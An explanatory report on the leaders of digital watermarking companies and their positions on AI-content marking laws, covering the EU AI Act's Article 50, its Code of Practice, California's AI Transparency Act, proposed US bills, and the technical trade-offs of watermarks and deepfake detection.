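# Leaders of digital watermarking companies and their stance on watermark mandates

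## The companies, their leaders and the laws at issue

An invisible watermark is a signal that software hides in an image, audio, video or text. People do not notice it, but a matching program called a detector can find it. Photo agencies have long used such marks to trace copies of their pictures, and central banks use related technology against counterfeiting. Now that generative AI has made convincing synthetic pictures and voices easy to produce, lawmakers want to use the same technique to label AI output. The European Union and California have laws in force that require AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their output, and members of the US Congress have proposed a national requirement. In this report, a watermark mandate is any law that requires AI companies, platforms or device makers to embed, keep or read such marks.

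The companies that sell watermarks have a commercial interest in these laws and know the technology well. Their leaders include Mathieu Desoubeaux of Imatag, Eric Wengrowski of Steg.AI, Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI and Riley McCormack, who ran Digimarc until July 2026.

### How an invisible watermark works

Watermarking takes two steps. In the first, embedding, software changes the content slightly according to a secret key. A simple scheme for photographs uses the key to assign +1 or −1 to every pixel in a random-looking pattern, then makes each +1 pixel a little brighter and each −1 pixel a little darker. If x is the original image, w the pattern and α the strength of the change, the marked image is x + αw. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the change is too small to see when α is 1.

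In the second step, detection, software with the same key subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its +1 or −1 and averages the results to get a score. The positive and negative terms nearly cancel in an unmarked picture but leave a remainder of about α in a marked one. In a picture of one million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 levels, chance alone would move the score by about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05, so a score of 1 would be about twenty standard deviations from the score expected for an unmarked picture. The detector reports a watermark when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of unmarked pictures wrongly flagged), but the detector then misses more marked pictures that editing has damaged.

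Commercial systems are more elaborate. Many use two neural networks, one trained to embed the mark and the other to read it, and the mark often carries an identifier in addition to showing that the content is watermarked. These systems also have to cope with cropping and rotation, which shift the pixels out of line with the key. To watermark text, the AI model favours certain words when several would fit, and the detector counts how often those words appear.

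A watermark is embedded in the content itself, while provenance metadata is information about origin and edits attached to the file. The leading metadata format is C2PA, an open standard for digitally signed metadata, whose records are called Content Credentials. Suppose an AI image generator watermarks a picture of a flooded street and attaches a Content Credential, and a user then posts the picture to a social network. The network typically shrinks the picture, compresses it again and writes a new file, which lacks the metadata unless the network deliberately copies it across. Compression weakens the watermark, but it is often still readable because it is in the pixels. A screenshot of the posted picture contains none of the original metadata but may still carry the watermark.

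When metadata does survive, anyone with standard software can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since, whereas reading a watermark generally requires its maker's own detector. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers must upload an image by hand to each AI company's system to learn whether it came from there.

Deepfake detection software looks for traces that the generating process leaves in a picture or a voice, and estimates how likely it is that AI made it. It relies on neither kind of mark, so investigators can try it on the output of a system that never marked anything. The result is only a probability, however, and a program trained on today's generators may do badly on next year's. If a watermark detector finds nothing in the picture of the flooded street, the picture may be a real photograph, the output of a generator that adds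 no marks, or a marked image whose watermark somebody has removed.

### The executives and their firms

McCormack came to Digimarc from investment management and became its chief executive in 2021. The company dates from the mid-1990s, is based in Oregon and is listed on Nasdaq. A group of central banks has used its technology against counterfeit currency for over 25 years, according to the second-quarter results that Digimarc (2026) published in August. Digimarc also sells to retailers and consumer brands for loss prevention and product authentication. Revenue for the quarter was $7.4 million, down from $8.0 million a year earlier.

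McCormack no longer runs the company. In June, Digimarc (2026) announced that Paul Carreiro, who had spent 25 years in business software, would take over on 6 July and that McCormack would remain on the board. The August results name Carreiro as chief executive. McCormack's statements on mandates while in office were therefore the company's position at the time, and Carreiro may or may not share it. Carreiro's published remarks on taking the job concern the market for authentication and do not mention legislation.

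Desoubeaux co-founded Imatag, a French company, to help photo agencies control where their pictures go and stop unauthorised use. The company also serves brands. CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, listed him as chief executive and co-founder when he spoke at its May 2025 event. In its biography of him, CEPIC describes him as an advocate of invisible watermarking for tracing content, but this does not establish what he thinks the law should require.

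Wengrowski co-founded Steg.AI and has led it as chief executive. The company grew out of his doctoral work at Rutgers University on using neural networks to hide messages in images. Its name is short for steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. The company sells watermarking software to organisations that want to protect and authenticate their media or find out who leaked it.

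Ahmed, a software engineer, co-founded Resemble AI and has led it as chief executive. Its main product is synthetic speech, which lets customers clone a voice and have it read any text aloud. The firm also sells audio watermarks and deepfake detection. Digimarc, Imatag and Steg.AI chiefly supply marking tools to others, while Resemble AI also makes the kind of content that the laws require companies to mark. The European Commission (2026) lists it among the signatories of the EU's code on marking such content.

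### The European Union's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets a marking rule for providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system and place it on the market. A provider whose system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. The Commission's guidance excludes source code, very short strings of characters and output that passes only between machines. Systems that only assist with standard editing are also exempt.

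Article 50(2) requires providers' technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but it does not prescribe watermarks in particular. Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider therefore does not break the law merely because somebody strips a mark, provided that the mark was about as strong as current technology and reasonable cost allow. A method that complies today may fall short once better ones are in general use.

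Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore faces a fine of at most €300,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office has a narrower role, which includes cases where one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

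The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones received no extra time, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duty now covers both. Jarovsky's account, published on 2 December, describes the fines that companies risk and mentions no case against any of them. There has been little time for one as of 5 December, three days after the grace period ended.

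### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50(2) leaves the choice of technique open, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*, 2026). In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues start from the premise that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements, so they ask signatories to apply at least two layers of marking to images, audio, video, and text inside formatted files such as PDFs.

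One layer is digitally signed metadata, with a time stamp if the system has a clock. The drafters name no product or standard, but IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the description. The other layer is an invisible watermark that is difficult to separate from the content. For the picture of the flooded street, the metadata gives a detailed and verifiable record while it lasts, and the watermark is a backup for when the network or a screenshot has removed the metadata.

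Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short passages need none. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that text watermarks are less reliable, and they let companies restrict the text detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators. Anthropic is an early example of compliance. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported in August that Claude models launched since 2 August put a statistical watermark in the text they generate, and that users cannot turn it off.

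Signatories may add fingerprinting or logging as a third layer. Fingerprinting means storing a condensed description of each output and later checking whether a suspect file matches it, while logging means keeping a record of the output itself. Bontcheva and colleagues treat both as supplements that cannot satisfy the rule alone. They also made forensic detection, their term for deepfake detection, optional because they did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's standard.

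Signatories must also supply a detector that reads the marks, in most cases free of charge. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in some way, for instance through a readable signpost in the content that shows which company's detector to use. This would spare fact-checkers the repeated manual uploads that IPTC describes.

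The Code lists what marks should withstand, including recompression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Companies must also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content. The Code sets no numerical threshold for surviving an attack or for false positives. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, and regulators may review the results.

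A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with Article 50(2) and show by other adequate means that it does so. The Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information. A signatory may use a different technique, even a single one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good. The EU thus mandates marking and makes watermarking the expected way to comply, without strictly requiring it of everyone. Providers may buy the technology from specialist suppliers, but they remain legally responsible.

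### The position in the United States

The closest American counterpart is California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed as SB 942 in 2024 and amended through AB 853 in 2025. Its core duties took effect in the same week as the EU rule and apply to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. Barnes & Thornburg note that these users need not be Californian, that the law covers images, video and audio but not text, and that the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately.

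A covered company must offer a free detection tool and include a "latent disclosure" in its output. This is a hidden record of the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, again to the extent technically feasible. As in Europe, the law sets out the required result but does not specifically require a watermark. Users must also be able to add a visible label.

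AB 853 extended the law beyond AI companies. As enacted, it requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to check users' posts for standard provenance data, show people what they find and not knowingly remove it. The threshold is two million monthly users. The social network in the earlier example would then have to keep the Content Credential it now discards. Makers of cameras, phones and other capture devices must ensure that devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 can place a latent disclosure in what they record.

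Much of this first appeared in AB 3211, which Assembly member Buffy Wicks introduced in 2024. The bill would have required AI companies to embed watermarks that were imperceptible and as hard to remove as possible. It would also have required large platforms to label content according to its provenance data, and makers of new cameras and recorders to offer a mark of authenticity. The legislature adjourned on 31 August 2024 without taking up the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Comprehensive AI Watermarking Legislation Passed in California* (2024), but it did pass SB 942, which the governor signed. Wicks also wrote AB 853, which revived the platform and device requirements in narrower form.

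Barnes & Thornburg wrote in August 2026 that no general federal law required disclosure that ordinary content was AI-generated. The most direct attempt to create such a requirement is the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which Representatives Valerie Foushee, Don Beyer and James Moylan reintroduced on 24 April 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), the bill would require machine-readable disclosures of origin in AI-generated images, video and audio. Platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users could not remove the disclosures and would have to show them to users. The bill provides only for guidelines for text.

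The National Institute of Standards and Technology would convene task forces on watermarking, fingerprinting and metadata. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would have two years to write the rules, and companies would have to comply 90 days after those rules took effect. Companies that followed industry guidelines approved by the commission would count as compliant.

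Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich reintroduced an older bill, the COPIED Act, in 2025, mainly to protect journalists and artists. It would have the standards agency develop provenance and watermarking standards, require AI tools to let creators attach provenance information to their work, and prohibit others from removing that information. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

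## What the executives ask lawmakers to require

McCormack and Ahmed have made their case to US legislators. McCormack submitted a statement to a Senate forum in November 2023 and testified in California in April 2024. Ahmed appeared before a Senate subcommittee that month. Wengrowski and Desoubeaux have publicly argued for watermarking, but neither appears to have said whether the law should require it.

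### McCormack's case for a federal standard

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to develop standards for authenticating content and labelling AI output, using tools such as watermarking. In *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, on Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published the same day, McCormack welcomed the order and also called for standards for the watermarking tools themselves and for industry to adhere to them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

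Three weeks later he developed the argument in *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks* (2023), a statement to Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who were holding a series of forums on AI. He complained that companies used the word "watermark" for technologies of very different strength, including some that were not watermarks at all. He wrote that a "Beware of Dog" sign is not a lock, and that a hook on a screen door is not a deadbolt on a steel one. He asked for a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard defining what counts as a watermark, and for companies across the US market to follow it.

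McCormack offered his own definition as a starting point. A trustworthy watermark must have all five of these properties:

- Covert and machine-readable: software can read the mark, and people almost always cannot see or hear it.
- Immutable: the mark becomes part of the content, so nobody can change the information in it, and it passes through every file format and distribution channel.
- Ubiquitous: the mark covers the whole item, which makes it harder to damage or remove.
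- Redundant: software can still read the mark after the item has suffered significant damage or manipulation.
- Secure: the mark carries its information in encrypted form, and its maker does not build it with open-source technology, a condition that other developers dispute.

If someone crops the picture of the flooded street to half its size, for example, a ubiquitous and redundant mark should still yield the full identifier. McCormack gave no figures for how much cropping a mark should survive or how often a detector may raise a false alarm, leaving such baseline specifications to NIST or a similar body.

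McCormack's definition excludes provenance metadata. He argued that anyone can strip metadata from a file and insert false information in its place, and that a cryptographic signature does not make this any harder. He is right about stripping but overstates the case on replacement, because a forger cannot reproduce the original signer's signature and a careful checker would notice the difference. McCormack still wanted to keep metadata, and proposed using the watermark to link a file to it. The watermark would hold an identifier that a detector could read and use to find a stored copy of the original record. In the Senate statement, he called the watermark the most critical layer of such a system.

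In February 2024 Digimarc (2024) announced that it had also joined NIST's new AI safety consortium. Its chief technology officer, Tony Rodriguez, said the company looked forward to collaborating with the other experts involved. That June the company commented on NIST's draft guidance about synthetic content. NIST's (2024) list of submissions includes Digimarc, spelled "Digimark", but not Imatag, Steg.AI or Resemble AI.

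### Marking and reading on every device

By the time of the Senate forum, several large technology companies had promised to watermark what their AI systems produce. McCormack called this "necessary but not sufficient". He wrote that malicious users would always find a generator that adds no marks, and that no single layer of security is infallible. He wanted people who make authentic content to have the option of marking it too. He also argued that requiring AI companies to embed watermarks has "no value" unless somebody reads them, and he wanted detection to be automatic. California's law and the EU Code now provide for free detectors, but someone still has to submit the suspect file.

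McCormack worried most about partial coverage. Some AI companies, social networks, apps and websites will never take part, and people who grow used to seeing labels may trust whatever lacks one. He called this "false certainty" and considered it more harmful than uncertainty. Since people create and view all digital content on devices, he proposed that smartphones, computers, tablets, servers and televisions should both embed and detect watermarks.

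Under the proposal, manufacturers would include the software in a regular update. A device would then watermark new synthetic content when someone creates and distributes it, and creators of authentic work could choose to mark theirs when they publish it. Whenever an app or browser displayed a marked item, the device would read the mark and could show the user the information it contains. McCormack estimated that the software could reach billions of devices "within a matter of weeks" once manufacturers agreed. He also expected copyright benefits. In the October statement, he asked for AI developers to check content for ownership marks before training on it. In November, he added that marks could help developers avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models are trained on other models' output.

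It is easier to see how devices would read watermarks under this plan than how they would embed them. A browser could check each image it displays if the industry agreed on a common watermark or the browser could read all the main ones. To embed a watermark, however, the device must identify the image as synthetic. A non-compliant generator running on a home computer saves an image file much as a photo editor does, and McCormack did not explain how the device would distinguish the two. His proposal would therefore help people who view marked content a good deal, but it would do less about non-compliant generators, which were part of his reason for making it.

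It is also unclear whether he wanted to compel device makers to take part. He told the senators that AI needed "enforceable guardrails", but the timetable in his proposal depended on manufacturers agreeing to participate.

McCormack came closer to endorsing a mandate in California, where AB 3211 would have placed duties on AI companies, large platforms and makers of recording devices. In *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack* (2024), his testimony to the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee on 24 April, he said that companies had used the tools needed for the bill's key provisions on a massive scale for years. He said over-the-air updates could deliver these tools to any device that creates or displays content, so companies could comply in "months, not years". The bill failed that August.

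McCormack's later experience with another product gives some reason for caution. Digimarc sells a watermark that protects gift cards from fraud, and shops can use it only after scanner manufacturers ship firmware containing Digimarc's software. In the earnings remarks that Digimarc (2026) published in March, McCormack called this step "the greatest source of historic timing risk" and said the three major manufacturers had committed to public timelines only in the past few months. Phone makers update their products much more often than scanner makers do, but in both cases another company has to agree to carry the software, test it and release it. The delivery time McCormack gave in 2023 began only after that agreement.

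### How Digimarc reads Article 50

McCormack did not mention AI marking laws in his March 2026 business update. He credited the C2PA standard with making customers aware of what watermarks can do, and noted that Digimarc helps lead the work on the standard's watermarking component. *Making Generative AI Safer* (Guinard and Rodriguez, 2026) gives the company's reading of the EU rule. Guinard, Digimarc's C2PA adviser, and Rodriguez, its chief technology officer, wrote it on 2 September, two months after McCormack stepped down as chief executive.

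They accept that C2PA metadata is machine-readable, as the AI Act requires. But they argue that a "minimal implementation" that only attaches metadata to a file may not be robust and reliable enough, because the metadata can be lost when someone posts the file on social media. They recommend adding a watermark that leads back to the full record. McCormack described this tether in 2023, and they now propose it as a way to meet a legal test that is in force.

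Their "may" is appropriate because, although the Code of Practice expects both layers, a company outside it could still try to satisfy a regulator with metadata alone, and there is no reported decision on whether that would succeed. Guinard and Rodriguez say that Digimarc contributed to the Code and co-chairs C2PA's watermarking task force, so the company helped write the documents it now interprets for customers. They neither ask the EU to change the law nor repeat the device-level proposal.

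### Ahmed's proposals for election audio

Ahmed's requests are narrower and concern elections. On 16 April 2024, he testified at a hearing on election deepfakes before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI* (2024), he proposed that all election-related audio carry a watermark, including political advertisements, campaign messages and candidates' public statements. The requirement would have covered candidates' real speech as well as synthetic voices. He did not say whether campaigns, broadcasters or AI companies would have to apply the watermark.

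Ahmed also proposed several measures to support this requirement. A certification programme would set standards for watermarks and admit only vetted technologies. Independent security experts would run regular stress tests that simulate real attacks. A central database would hold the watermarked recordings, and voters could upload a suspicious clip to an app or website for an instant check. He also wanted a public register of all AI-generated election content, and a national task force of companies, agencies, academics and civil society groups to develop standards for using AI in elections.

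Ahmed suggested fines, legal action and the loss of broadcasting licences for outlets that knowingly distribute AI-generated misinformation. He expected these penalties to also encourage compliance with labelling rules, but proposed no specific penalty for leaving a recording unmarked.

Ahmed offered Resemble AI's own watermark, PerTh, as an example of suitable technology. It relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and pitch. The software places data where louder sounds will hide it, and according to Ahmed the data survives speed changes and conversion to MP3. The detector can recover the data from any part of a recording except silence.

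This durability is hard to reconcile with his description of the watermark as a "tamper-evident seal", because a seal shows tampering by breaking. If a candidate says "I will not close the hospital" and somebody cuts the word "not", the remaining audio carries the mark, and a detector that can read it from any part of the recording would still report a valid watermark. Voters would discover the edit only by comparing the clip with the registered original. Much of the protection in Ahmed's plan would therefore come from the database, and a law that required the watermark without the database would not address this kind of deception.

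After the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Ahmed in writing whether voters deserved full transparency, and whether he agreed that the country could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments or a patchwork of state laws. In *Questions for the Record*, Ahmed (2024) replied that transparency was essential. He supported legislation requiring clear labels on AI-generated election content, and repeated his calls for a public database and voter education. He did not directly say whether voluntary commitments or state laws were enough, and he did not mention watermarks. His support for a labelling law shows that he wanted some federal legislation, but such a law requires a notice that people can see or hear, not a hidden mark.

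He could have used a commercial argument against relying on voluntary marking. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) points out that providers often want to let customers create content with no visible or invisible sign of its artificial origin. A company that marks its output while its competitors do not may lose those customers, and a mandate removes that disadvantage by binding every company.

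### Ahmed's guidance on the EU rule

In 2026 Ahmed wrote about watermark law for customers, not legislators. In *The Sovereign Frontline*, a post of 11 May about a webinar with the telecoms company Telnyx, Ahmed (2026) warned businesses that use synthetic voices to prepare for Article 50 of the AI Act. He wrote that the burden of complying fell on the deployer (the business using an AI system) and not on the AI provider, and that the maximum fine was €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Both statements are wrong. Article 50(2) places the marking duty on providers, and the maximum fine for breaking it is €15 million or 3%. The higher figures apply to practices the Act bans outright.

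Resemble AI's *Complete Guide to EU AI Act Watermarking Requirements for Generative AI* (2026), which lists Ahmed as a contributor, states the fine and the division of duties correctly. The guide, first published on 29 June and updated on 4 August, says that providers must mark their output and deployers must disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them. A deployer cannot use the provider's hidden mark as its disclosure, because people need a notice they can perceive without special tools.

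The guide describes the Act as technology-neutral and recommends watermarking as the most practical way to comply for audio, images and video. Like the Code, it calls for both metadata and an invisible watermark. For audio, it advises readers to test whether a mark survives compression, trimming, changes of format, speed and pitch, and being uploaded to and downloaded from the platforms they use. It also advises them to keep records of both failed and successful tests.

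This advice is stricter than the law in one respect. According to the advice, an audio watermark that does not survive compression, sharing and editing "does not meet the standard", whereas Article 50(2) requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. Ahmed does not say in either document whether he thinks the EU's rule is good. The only evidence that he supports required watermarks is therefore his 2024 testimony, which concerned American elections and covered only audio.

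### Wengrowski's argument from scale

In an interview with Quartz, a business news site, Wengrowski recalled that a convincing fake once required great skill at cutting and pasting, or the resources of a film studio. Generative AI has made realistic fakes cheap to produce, and social media distributes them widely. People can no longer reliably tell what is real by looking, so he wants a way to establish trust that works on very large volumes of content. He proposes joining a watermark to a Content Credential, which would tell people who later receive an image where it came from and perhaps who made it. He said that building the world's best deepfake detector "isn't a real solution".

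Wengrowski gave no figures, but a hypothetical example illustrates the point. If a platform receives ten million real photographs a day and its deepfake detector has a false positive rate of 1%, it will wrongly flag 100,000 photographs a day, and somebody must review each one or leave the error in place. A watermark detector with a high threshold avoids nearly all such errors because it searches for a known pattern. The creator also records the origin only once, and every later viewer can use that record.

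These advantages apply only to content that somebody has watermarked. Wengrowski told Quartz that Steg.AI's customers include AI companies that want to identify their output, photographers and camera makers that want to identify real pictures, and governments and businesses that want to authenticate official material. People who make fakes to deceive have no such reason to watermark them, so investigators have to rely on deepfake detection instead. Ahmed, whose company sells both watermarking and deepfake detection, asked the Senate to support both.

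Marking works better as more companies do it, which could be used to argue for a mandate or to encourage voluntary marking of authentic content. Wengrowski did not use the argument for either purpose in the interview. He was commenting on the market when he said that the White House's strong support for watermarking had changed attitudes to a technology that investors had regarded as a relic of the 1990s. His stated ambition in NYU's *Beyond the Bench*, a university profile, is for Steg.AI to watermark every piece of media its customers put out, so that they know it is theirs, where it goes and who manipulates it. This is a service that owners choose to buy. The notes that The Media Copilot (2024) published with a podcast interview describe the watermark as an "invisible QR code" that helps creators keep control of their work, and include no opinion from him on legislation.

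### Desoubeaux and photographers' rights

Desoubeaux starts from a problem older than generative AI, which is that photo agencies lose track of the pictures they send out. Imatag's presentation to picture agencies, *Secure and Monitor Your Visual Content* (2018), put the share of web images without metadata at 97% and proposed to identify them by linking their metadata to an invisible watermark. According to CEPIC's *Mathieu Desoubeaux, Speaker of the Legal Webinar* (2020), businesses lose a great deal of value when credits and metadata disappear, whether they sell pictures or would benefit from knowing where their pictures appear. CEPIC's *Speaker of the day* (2022) reported his conviction that people underestimate the value of images and that businesses must defend it.

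In July, Imatag (2026) announced a partnership with ImageRights, a copyright enforcement firm. "An image should carry its origin with it, everywhere it travels," Desoubeaux said in the announcement. Imatag says it gives each distributed picture an identifier tied to the picture's owner, licence and recipient. Its software then searches the web for marked copies, and ImageRights seeks payment for unauthorised uses. The identifier can distinguish two nearly identical frames from the same shoot that an agency licensed to different clients.

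He was talking about copyright enforcement and did not mention Article 50, which would begin to apply twelve days later, so that sentence does not show that he supports a universal marking rule. An AI company complying with Article 50 must show that a machine made or altered the content, while an agency tracing a leaked photograph needs to know which client received that copy. A mandate on AI companies would not by itself let photographers trace leaked copies.

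Imatag has gone a little further as a company, urging platforms, developers and standards bodies to adopt frameworks such as C2PA (Imatag, 2025). It also wanted creators to control whether metadata reveals their location or identity. It did not ask for adoption to be required by law. In the same release, Desoubeaux says only that "the integrity of digital content must be protected". He appears to have made no public statement on the AI Act in French or English.

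### The four positions compared

The table covers only the executives' proposals for what lawmakers, industry or public bodies should do. A blank cell means the executive has no view on record.

| Executive | Who would have to mark | What would carry a mark | Who would read the marks | Who would set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCormack | AI companies, with device makers supplying the software | AI output; authentic content if its creator chooses | Users' devices, automatically; AI developers before training | NIST |
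| Ahmed | | All election-related audio | Voters and election officials | A certification programme |
| Wengrowski | | | | |
| Desoubeaux | | | | |

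## Disputes over the design of a mandate and who gains from it

McCormack and Ahmed both wanted lawmakers to act on watermarking. Critics question whether the law should require watermarks, and vendors disagree about how much of the technology to publish. The vendors also have a financial stake in both questions.

### Whether companies would mark without a law

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators before the EU duty applied. The three Maastricht University researchers worked out how Article 50 would apply to four common ways of offering a generator, such as a company running its own model in its own app. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of the systems and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in 8%.

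The 8% figure partly reflects a strict reading of the law. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a label only if it was in the image itself, because a notice in the app's interface disappears when somebody shares the picture. Private watermarks complicate any such survey because outsiders cannot read them to confirm they are there. Meta, for example, said it watermarked its images but did not share the model that detects the mark.

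Even allowing for some hidden marks, the survey suggests that many companies will not mark their output adequately unless they have to. It cannot show whether the duty has changed their behaviour. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool, so others could repeat the count now that the grace period is over.

The duty also has a gap because it applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not to the models inside them. A company that builds a website on a model must mark its output, but a developer that only publishes the model for others to download does not have to mark anything. Open-source systems are not exempt, but end-users have no duties under the Act, so someone who runs a downloaded model at home can produce unmarked pictures. McCormack hoped to solve this problem by putting watermarking software on every device.

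The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed the EU's approach in July 2024. *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, by Lisinska and Castro, argues that the qualities the Act demands conflict. A more robust watermark usually changes the content more, which lowers its quality. In the simple scheme that brightens and darkens pixels, for example, if compression removes 90% of a mark of strength 1, the detector's score falls from 1 to 0.1, only two standard deviations above chance. A mark of strength 5 would still score 0.5, or ten standard deviations above chance, but it shifts every pixel by five levels of brightness, which viewers may notice in a clear sky.

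Lisinska and Castro also pointed out that, without a common standard, one company's detector may not read another's watermark. They quoted an unnamed Commission official who had told a reporter that "over time the technology will mature", and replied that nobody could be sure of this. They wanted the AI Office to require watermarking only for types of media for which the technology was "provably secure and robust". They argued that acting sooner risked confusing consumers and distracting from other work on misinformation.

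McCormack also complained about missing standards but drew the opposite conclusion, that government should write them. The Code of Practice has since addressed part of the criticism by setting a deadline for making detectors work together, and under the Act's feasibility limit, companies need not use a watermark that spoils their pictures. But the same limit lets a company comply with a mark that a determined person can remove. The case for acting now therefore depends on how much good an imperfect mark does. Lisinska and Castro's test of provable security would postpone the duty indefinitely for any medium in which nobody can prove that a watermark is secure.

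### Marking authentic content as well as AI output

Article 50(2) covers only content that AI has generated or manipulated. McCormack told the senators that nobody had ever built a reliable system of authenticity by marking only the inauthentic items. Central banks, for example, put security features in genuine notes because counterfeiters would never label their own. Likewise, a photographer who marks a real picture of a flooded street can later show where it came from, even if people who make fakes don't mark theirs.

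Most genuine recordings will have no mark for years to come. Archives are full of unmarked material, many people will keep their old phones, and some witnesses will not want an identifier in their footage. If viewers learn to treat a mark as the sign of a real video, they may dismiss real videos that lack one. McCormack asked only that creators have the option of marking their work, but people may come to expect marks once most professional pictures carry them.

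Marking only synthetic content can also mislead deepfake detection software, according to *The Watermark Can't Be Optional Anymore. So We Made It the Default* by Obaid Ahmed (2026), Resemble AI's head of product (Zohaib Ahmed is the chief executive). If developers train a detector on marked synthetic speech and unmarked human speech, he wrote, it may learn to detect the watermark instead of signs of fakery.

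He was describing an experiment in Müller and Debus's *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026). Both work at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, and Müller also works at Resemble AI. They trained two copies of the same detector on a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. For one copy, they added Resemble AI's PerTh watermark to every synthetic training clip and left the real speech unmarked. They trained the other copy only on unmarked clips.

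They then tested both copies on 71,237 clips, with and without the watermark. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it flags real speech. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

| Clips carrying the watermark in the test | Detector trained on unmarked clips | Detector trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
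| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

A detector trained on watermarked fakes looked nearly perfect when the fakes carried the mark. But when Müller and Debus left the mark off, it missed 80% of the fakes at its normal setting, compared with 37% for a copy that was not trained this way. When they marked real speech, it flagged 58% of the recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the copy. It was also about nine percentage points worse on two other collections of unmarked speech. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern.

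Müller and Debus found a milder version of the problem in a commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 4 of 100 genuine English clips, and 13 of 100 after they added the PerTh watermark. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained a substantial amount of PerTh-marked speech. Nine extra false alarms in 100 clips is only a rough measure of the effect, but the increase matters because somebody could add the watermark to a genuine recording of a politician to make it look fake. Removing the watermark from synthetic speech did not help it evade this detector, which also recognised other signs of synthesis and still caught almost every fake.

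Müller and Debus fixed this by retraining their detector on marked and unmarked copies of every clip, real and fake, so that the watermark no longer indicated whether a clip was real. Adding the mark to real speech then changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar recordings, the retrained detector did about as well as the version trained only on unmarked speech.

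Developers can correct this in their own training data, so the experiment does not show that the law should require marks on real recordings. But a marking law will put more watermarked synthetic speech into training collections, and the experiment does show that developers who ignore the imbalance will build worse detectors.

Obaid Ahmed claimed that only a company that builds both the watermark and the detector would catch this problem, which is an argument for buying both from Resemble AI. But a detector developer needs only the watermark's embedding software, and Resemble AI released the original PerTh as open source in 2023. If a watermark's maker keeps its embedding software secret, rival developers cannot easily add that watermark to their real clips.

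### Open or secret technology

McCormack took the opposite view to Resemble AI on publication. He made it a condition that the technology not be open source, citing the risk from bad actors, but he did not distinguish between publishing the method and publishing the key, which carry very different risks.

In the scheme that brightens and darkens pixels, the method is public and the pattern of +1s and −1s is secret. Someone who knows the method but not the pattern cannot subtract the mark directly. Anyone who has the pattern could subtract the mark from an AI image or add it to a genuine photograph. Cryptographers generally assume that attackers will learn how a system works, so they rely on keeping only the key secret.

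Watermarks built on neural networks make that separation harder, because the trained embedder and detector can serve as the key. A developer that publishes both lets anyone add the mark, but also lets attackers keep altering a file on their own computers until the detector no longer finds the mark. McCormack's concern is well founded for such a system, but weaker for an open-source program that lets each user choose a secret key.

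Someone who runs an open-source image model on their own computer can also skip the watermark if the program adds it after generating the picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, working with partners, used an open-source library containing both an embedder and a detector in some of their models. Meta and other researchers have worked on building the mark into the generation process itself, which would leave no separate step to remove.

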